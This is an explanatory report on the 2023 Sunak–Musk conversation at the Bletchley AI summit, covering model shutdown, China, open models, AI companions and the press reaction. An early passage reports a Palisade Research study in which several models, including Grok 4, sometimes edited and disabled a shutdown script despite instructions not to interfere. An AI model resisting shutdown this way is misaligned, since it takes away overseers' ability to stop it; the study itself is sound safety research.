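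A model is much harder to switch off than a robot. It is a very large file of numbers, and anyone with the file and enough computing power can run it. A company may run thousands of copies at once in several data centres, so cutting the power to one building stops only the copies there. The company can stop the rest by acting at every data centre, but this interrupts every customer who depends on them. It cannot switch off a copy that someone has stolen, or one that it published itself. The roundtable on unpredictable advances, chaired by Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, noted that nobody can withdraw an openly released model that turns out to be dangerous.

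SB 1047, a vetoed California bill that Musk had supported, would have required developers to be able to fully shut down the models they controlled, but not copies outside their control.

Later experiments have shown why Musk was right to want the off switch outside the software. Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies the behaviour of AI systems, gave models a series of simple problems and warned them that a script would shut down their computer before they had finished. In *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025), it reported that several models, including xAI's Grok 4, sometimes disabled the script, even when instructed not to interfere. They could do this because the script was a file they could edit. The setting was artificial, and the models may have given too much weight to finishing the task.

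### China

Sunak told Musk that inviting China had not been an easy decision. Henshall reported that Sunak's predecessor, Liz Truss, had written to him that she was "deeply disturbed" by the invitation because the Chinese government used AI to curtail freedom. Sunak thought a serious conversation required China's presence, and he asked Musk whether the Chinese could be trusted.

Musk did not answer the question about trust directly. He called inviting China "essential" and said the effort would be pointless without it. The objection he heard most often to regulating AI was that China would ignore the rules and "jump into the lead". Safety rules slow developers down and cost them money, so if one leading country does not apply them, it gains on the others, who then have a reason to drop them too. Musk believed the objection was based on a mistaken view of China. He had visited the country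 earlier in 2023 and told Sunak that AI safety had been his main subject with its leaders, who "took it seriously".

No independent account of those meetings exists to compare with his. China brought in rules for generative AI in August 2023, but they mostly covered what chatbots might tell the public, including about politics. The rules are some evidence that China was willing to regulate, and they lend some support to Truss's worry about what the regulation was for.

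Musk also had business reasons to stay on good terms with Beijing. Tesla's Shanghai factory produced more than half of the cars the company delivered in 2022, and it needed the goodwill of the Chinese authorities. That is a reason to treat his report of the Chinese leaders' attitude with care, but it does not weaken his argument about competition, which Sunak accepted without having the same business interest. Truss had objected to China's invitation, but her objection did not explain how a safety agreement could work without one of the leading AI powers.

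China's signing of the Bletchley Declaration encouraged Sunak, but the declaration was general, and China did not join the next day's statement on testing. Much the same division has continued since. China attended the Seoul summit in May 2024 but did not sign the ministers' statement, although the Chinese company Zhipu joined xAI and others in making voluntary safety commitments. That November, the United States, Britain and others launched a network of AI safety institutes that did not include China. In the same month, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

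The positions were reversed at the Paris summit in February 2025, when China signed the closing statement and the United States and Britain refused. That July, China proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation, possibly based in Shanghai. In February 2026, all three countries endorsed the New Delhi summit declaration, which relied on voluntary measures.

China has therefore been as willing to take part as Musk said it would be, at least when the text was general. It is still unknown whether China would accept rules that slowed its own companies, and the United States has shown little interest in such rules either. The two countries have also grown more suspicious of each other. In September 2026 American security agencies accused six Chinese companies of copying American models on an "industrial scale" by training their own models on the outputs. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to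 train home-grown rivals* (2026) reported that Chinese officials, in talks that July, had defended the technique as standard practice. Britain hopes to use its 2027 presidency of the G20, which includes China, to reach an agreement on human control of AI.

### Open models, AI friends and moderation

Sunak also asked about open-source AI, meaning models that anyone can download and run. He said some people feared that criminals would use them, while others thought them critical to innovation. Musk estimated that open models were 6 to 12 months behind closed ones. If AI improved fivefold a year, a model a year behind would be five times worse, and he thought this "might be an OK situation". He leaned slightly towards openness because people could at least look inside, though he said they would find "a gigantic file of inscrutable numbers". He expected open models to reach human-level intelligence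 eventually and did not know what to do about it.

The delay has since shortened, at least on general benchmarks. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated that the best open model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best public closed ones in December 2026. By Musk's arithmetic, a three-month delay makes a model only about one and a half times worse. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026), the research group Epoch AI found a longer delay of six to seven months for cybersecurity, still at the low end of Musk's range. Whatever safety he saw in the delay has shrunk. His own company has also released open models, starting with Grok-1 in March 2024.

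When Sunak asked what excited him most, Musk named AI tutors and then AI friends. He said an AI that remembered every conversation, and had permission to read everything a person had written, might know that person better than they knew themselves. One of his sons had learning disabilities and found it hard to make friends, he said, and an AI friend would be great for him. Sunak called the answer surprising.

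In July 2025 xAI added animated companions to its Grok app. The best known was Ani, a flirtatious anime-style character very different from the patient friend Musk had described for his son. A company that sells companionship by subscription also has a reason to keep customers talking, which may not be good for someone who already finds human company difficult.

Sunak asked about moderation on X, where Musk had come to rely less on employees and more on Community Notes. Users write these notes to correct misleading posts, and a note appears publicly if people who usually disagree rate it as helpful. Musk argued that censors have biases and that "whoever appoints the censors is effectively in control of information". He preferred a "consensus driven approach to truth". His argument against a small group of moderators is fair, but the owner of X still decides how Community Notes works and which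 posts the site promotes.

Meta announced in January 2025 that it would replace its American fact-checkers with a similar system. Notes can correct a false claim, but they do little about material that harms someone simply by being posted. In January 2026 the British regulator Ofcom began investigating X after users used Grok to produce sexualised images of real people.

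## How the press, politicians and organisers received it

Criticism began before the conversation took place. Sunak had announced it with a video on X in which the "10" on the Downing Street door turned into the site's logo. Tania Duarte, co-founder of We and AI, a non-profit that promotes public understanding of AI, at first thought the video was a joke. She told PoliticsHome's *AI Experts Find Rishi Sunak And Elon Musk Interview "Depressing"* that the government was giving "the seat of democracy" to a private firm. Earlier that year, a European Commission study had found a higher proportion of disinformation on X than on any other large social network. Jack Stilgoe, a professor of science policy at University College London, said a prime minister who was serious about policy would have invited different people.

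Sunak told the BBC on the first day of the summit that Musk had invested in and developed AI, and had talked about its risks for over a decade. He added that Musk was only one of many chief executives there. Musk's record was a good reason to invite him, but it did not explain why the prime minister should interview him. A Conservative backbencher told PoliticsHome that the only thing worse than talking to Musk was not talking to him. A Labour shadow minister agreed that the government had to engage with someone so powerful, but called the planned interview "sycophantic and desperate".

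### Sunak as interviewer

Most reviews of the evening were about Sunak's manner. Stacey (2023) called him an "eager chatshow host" in the Guardian article *'Fireside chat' Musk on charm setting as Sunak becomes talkshow host*. In *Excited schoolboy Sunak gushes as mentor Musk warns of humanoid robot catastrophe*, O’Grady (2023) compared him to a head boy who had written to invite a famous man to speak at the school and could not believe his luck. According to The New European's *Sunak’s toadying interview with Elon Musk*, nobody had foreseen that the prime minister would be asking the questions. Another of the paper's columnists could not imagine Theodore Roosevelt hosting a public Q&A with the steel magnate Andrew Carnegie.

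Some complaints came from Sunak's own side. Ed Vaizey, a Conservative peer and former minister, called Musk's inclusion a "pathetic gimmick" and said Sunak was playing "Mini-Me" to Musk, LBC reported. Lloyd Evans, writing in the Spectator, a magazine usually friendly to the Conservatives, asked in *Elon and Rishi’s unseemly love-in* (2023) why a prime minister was inviting a foreign billionaire to shape British regulation ahead of parliament.

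Sunak's politeness is understandable, since he was the host and wanted Musk to think well of Britain as a place to invest. The arrangements for the event are harder to defend, because they left nobody else to ask awkward questions. The New Statesman's reporter sat in the back rows with the rest of the press, who were not allowed to ask questions, and X had exclusive rights to broadcast the event.

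A Sky News analysis, republished as Newsio's *Rishi Sunak wanted to impress Elon Musk as he giggled along*, pointed out that Musk could help or restrain Ukraine's war effort through Starlink, his satellite internet service, and could offer Gaza a connection that Israel had denied it. Either decision might conflict with British foreign policy, but Sunak raised neither. O'Grady noted that Sunak also let Musk describe X as a site devoted to truth.

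The New Statesman found an omission closer to the evening's subject. Musk told Sunak that he agreed with the vast majority of regulations, but less than a month earlier he had posted that civilisation was "being slowly strangled to death one regulation at a time". The two statements may be compatible, since a person can accept most rules individually and still object to their number. But Musk was recommending a referee for his own industry, and Sunak could have asked which view would guide him when the referee scrutinised xAI.

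A specific question from the audience about fake accounts on X led Musk to admit that they might become "an insurmountable problem next year", because software could now pass the tests meant to tell people from bots. Evans, who had found the rest of the evening vague, thought this an astonishing admission. Musk's solution was to charge each user a small fee, which would be ruinous for anyone running a billion accounts.

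The critics slightly exaggerated Sunak's meekness. Matthew Gill of the Institute for Government, a London think tank, wrote that Sunak had not challenged Musk's claims that work would become optional. But Sunak had objected that work gives people purpose, and Evans thought the prediction alarmed him.

Labour kept raising the subject in parliament. On 15 November Keir Starmer, then leader of the opposition, accused Sunak of "fanboying" over Musk, in The Independent's clip *Starmer accuses Sunak of ‘fanboying’ over Elon Musk in heated exchange*. A week later the Labour MP Daniel Zeichner said that the world had "cringed" at Sunak's welcome, and asked what the prime minister had hoped to learn from a man whose latest outburst was driving advertisers off X. Sunak replied that Zeichner, who represented Cambridge of all places, did not understand what technology companies did for economic growth.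 He said that the rest of the world had seen Britain take a lead in deciding how to regulate a technology that would transform people's lives. Sunak did not defend Musk in this reply, which is recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Oral Answers to Questions Debate* (2023) and is his fullest public defence from that month.

### The remark about regular pay

Sunak's most politically damaging remark was about entrepreneurship rather than AI. Musk had said that Britain needed a "mindset change" in favour of people who start companies. Sunak agreed, and asked how a country could import the culture of places like Silicon Valley, where people are "unafraid to give up the security of a regular pay cheque" and are comfortable with failure. He admitted that this would be hard to do overnight.

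Jonathan Ashworth, a Labour frontbencher, called Sunak out of touch. He said that during the worst cost-of-living crisis in memory, Sunak was telling Musk he wished the public would give up their jobs and be ready to fail. Sunak was talking about would-be founders, not the public as a whole, and many economists and ministers have made the same point about British business.

The New European objected more convincingly that people who leave a salary to start a company can usually afford to fail, and that Sunak's party had spent years cutting the benefits that might have supported everyone else. If that is right, the obstacle is money more than attitude. The columnist added that few people in Britain were clinging to a salary more conspicuously than Sunak, who was putting off an election he expected to lose.

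### Whether they said anything new

Freddy Gray, also in the Spectator, was kinder about the evening's tone but harsher about its content. In *The banality of Elon's chat with Rishi* (2023), he found the two men "amiable and benign" and thought the event was hard to hate but equally hard to enjoy. He called the talk "essentially banal" because everyone had already had the same conversation many times that year. He regretted that Musk's remarks about truth did not lead to a discussion of what morality people should build into intelligent machines. The business audience instead asked about guardrails and growth equity.

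Other reviewers doubted the predictions. Evans recalled experts in the 1970s promising that the silicon chip would replace all manual jobs by 2000. The New Statesman complained that Sunak had not asked where the energy and materials for an age of abundance would come from. The New European thought it obvious that killer robots should have off switches, but credited Musk with a sound point about open models.

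Gray was right that little of this was new to people who followed AI. But most voters did not follow it, and an old argument can still be useful to someone hearing it for the first time. An obvious safety measure can also be a good one, particularly if manufacturers have not yet adopted it.

The talk also passed over harms that AI was already causing. In *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, Michael Frank saw the talk as a fitting end to a summit that had put long-term risks first. He quoted Kamala Harris's speech at the American embassy on the opening day, in which she asked of an elderly man thrown off his healthcare plan by a faulty algorithm, "is that not existential for him?" Frank also reported that most of the civil society groups in London that week had met separately at the British Library because they were not invited to the summit.

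### Whether Musk overshadowed the summit

Stacey wrote that British officials had "crowed for days" about attracting Musk, the world's richest man. In its analysis, Sky called his attendance "undoubtedly a coup" that lent the summit significance, but questioned whether the interview was wise. The New European wrote that Sunak had been about to have a rare success when he "had to throw Elon Musk into the mix".

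The Press Association report carried by LBC on 3 November gives some support to that complaint. It opened with the row over regular pay and went on to genies, robots and AI friends. It mentioned the agreement on testing AI models only twice, briefly, and once described it as a promise by companies not to release models until someone had tested their safety. The published statement contains no such promise. But this report was about the conversation, and other coverage was different. Gill, in *Rishi Sunak’s AI summit gamble paid off*, remembered prime-time news full of driverless cars and possible cures for cancer, which he thought would have pleased the prime minister.

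On 8 November, Clifford listed the summit's achievements to a committee of MPs: the Bletchley Declaration, the scientific report, the testing agreement, two further summits, and getting AI safety onto the international agenda at all. None of these depended on Musk. According to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023), Clifford said that in the summer the organisers would probably have settled for getting AI safety onto the agenda.

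He spent longest on testing. OpenAI had tested GPT-4 for six months before releasing it, he said, but it had no serious competitor then. He expected commercial pressure to make testing for that long much harder with the next model. Private companies also lacked the knowledge to test for the most extreme biological and cyber threats, because governments keep that knowledge secret. He told the MPs, in firmer terms than the published text, that nine companies had agreed to work with governments on testing their next models before release.

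Clifford also denied that China had refused to join the testing session. He said the organisers had decided early on to limit it to "like-minded" countries because the testing would be intrusive and touched on national security. Chinese and Western AI companies, he added, did not serve each other's markets in any case. If his account is right, China's absence from the testing statement is not evidence that Beijing was reluctant to take part.

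Outside commentators mostly approved of the summit. Gill judged that two weeks earlier its results would have looked like "the upper end of plausible outcomes", though he thought its aims were narrow and doubted that voters would notice. Frank called it a substantive contribution to the governance of AI, "perhaps unlike the Musk-Sunak conversation". Musk did give Sunak some political cover by calling China's presence essential, as that invitation had caused Sunak the most trouble at home. Gill found the conversation "oddly deferential" and wondered whether Downing Street had needed to give Musk so much control to secure it.

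### Sunak's motives and his later jobs

Many people suspected that Sunak was looking for work. The shadow minister who spoke to PoliticsHome before the event thought Sunak was promoting himself for a job on the American west coast after the election. Moore (2023) joked about the same idea in *When Rishi met Elon*, a few hours before the talk. The London Economic quoted unnamed insiders who called the talk "the most extravagant job interview in history".

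The New Statesman thought Sunak was more concerned with keeping the job he had. It cited research from King's College London in which 40 per cent of Conservative voters who had backed Brexit described themselves as "anti-woke". It suggested that Musk, who shared their views and owned a social network, might do for Sunak what Rupert Murdoch's newspapers had done for earlier prime ministers. The New European thought Sunak simply admired Musk and wanted to meet him. It argued that nobody gets hired by looking too keen in public, and that Musk was too erratic to return a favour. These explanations were all guesses, though the New European's needs the fewest assumptions.

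Sunak left office in July 2024 after losing the general election. In October 2025 he became a paid, part-time senior adviser to both Microsoft and Anthropic. The Advisory Committee on Business Appointments, which then vetted jobs for former ministers, set the same main conditions for each role. Until July 2026, two years after he left office, he could not lobby the British government for either company, approach it on their behalf or advise them on bids for its contracts, and he had to keep to strategy, economics and geopolitics. A ban on using privileged information has no end date. Sunak told the committee he would give his pay to the Richmond Project, a charity he had founded with his wife.

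The Advisory Committee on Business Appointments concluded in its *Advice Letter* (2025) on Sunak's Anthropic post that nobody could reasonably see it as a reward for what he had done in office. He had met the company only in group meetings, including a round table with Amodei in May 2023. He said that Anthropic contacted him after he had stepped down as leader of the opposition. His dealings with Microsoft had been closer, and in November 2023 he had announced its plan to invest £2.5 billion in Britain. In its *Advice Letter* (2025) on his Microsoft post, the committee found no decision that he could reasonably be thought to have taken in anticipation of the job.

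The sceptics were right that Sunak would go to work for American technology companies. The letters are evidence against a bargain, but the committee relied largely on what Sunak, the companies and civil servants told it, and it was not examining why he had interviewed Musk. A politician can also improve his standing with an industry without anyone promising him anything. Still, flattering Musk would have been an odd way to impress Anthropic, which competes with xAI. Sunak's career in finance and his record on AI policy would have recommended him without the interview.

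Two of his former colleagues also went to work for Anthropic. Liam Booth-Smith, his chief of staff in Downing Street, joined in May 2025, according to the Advisory Committee on Business Appointments' *Liam Booth-Smith* (2025). Clifford followed in September 2026, to manage the company's relations with governments outside North America. He had planned to remain chair of ARIA, a public agency that funds research and buys Anthropic's services, but MPs objected, and within five days he announced that he would step down.

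The Next Web's *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job* stressed that nobody had accused Clifford of anything improper. It also reported a broader concern from Tom Brake of the campaign group Unlock Democracy that officials who take detailed knowledge of AI policy to a company can weaken the government's position when it later wants to argue for caution. In openDemocracy's *Matt Clifford joining Anthropic makes a joke of the UK’s Sovereign AI*, another campaigner, Tom Darling, called for a compulsory cooling-off period. These are reasonable concerns about Whitehall's relationship with the AI industry, but they do not depend on Musk's appearance at Lancaster House.

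### Musk and Starmer's government

Relations between Musk and the British government collapsed soon after Labour took power. Ministers reportedly did not invite him to their investment summit in October 2024 because he had posted repeatedly about that summer's riots in English towns. Sunak had been mocked for being too eager to please Musk, but a columnist in The Spectator Australia mocked Starmer for excluding him, comparing the decision to something a student union would do.

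In January 2025 Musk accused Starmer of being "complicit in the rape of Britain". He was referring to gangs that had sexually abused girls in several towns, and to Starmer's time as chief prosecutor from 2008 to 2013. Fortune (2025) noted that Starmer had begun prosecuting such gangs during that time. Musk also called Jess Phillips, the minister responsible for tackling violence against women, a "rape genocide apologist" and said she belonged in prison. ABC News' *UK leader Starmer slams 'lies and misinformation' after attacks from Elon Musk* reported Starmer's reply that serious threats to Phillips and others meant "a line has been crossed". Starmer's two main rivals on the right had accommodated Musk's views, according to *Week-in-Review* (2025).

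Starmer had used Musk in a joke in 2023, but fourteen months later he was responding to him as an opponent. Their quarrel makes some of the early criticism look shrewder. Sky had warned in its analysis that Sunak was treating a man with independent political power as a celebrity guest, and the New Statesman had compared Musk to a press baron. Musk later used X to campaign in British politics, although too late to help Sunak. This was not certain in November 2023, when Musk dealt with the government mainly on AI safety. Slobodian, in *How Rishi Sunak became the first Silicon Valley prime minister*, later recalled the evening mainly for the prime minister's deference.

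In an interview published in 2026, Sunak said he wished he had "spoken to the country more about the change that is coming". He had also become less confident about jobs. He said new technologies had always created work in the end, but AI was spreading so fast, and into so many occupations at once, that jobs might be lost well before new ones appeared. This is closer to Musk's view than to the one Sunak took in their conversation at Lancaster House. Elliott, in *Rishi Sunak On AI*, credited Sunak with "something of a legacy" for starting to prepare Britain, but also described him as paid to fend off regulators. The official letters describe a narrower job, with no lobbying of the British government.
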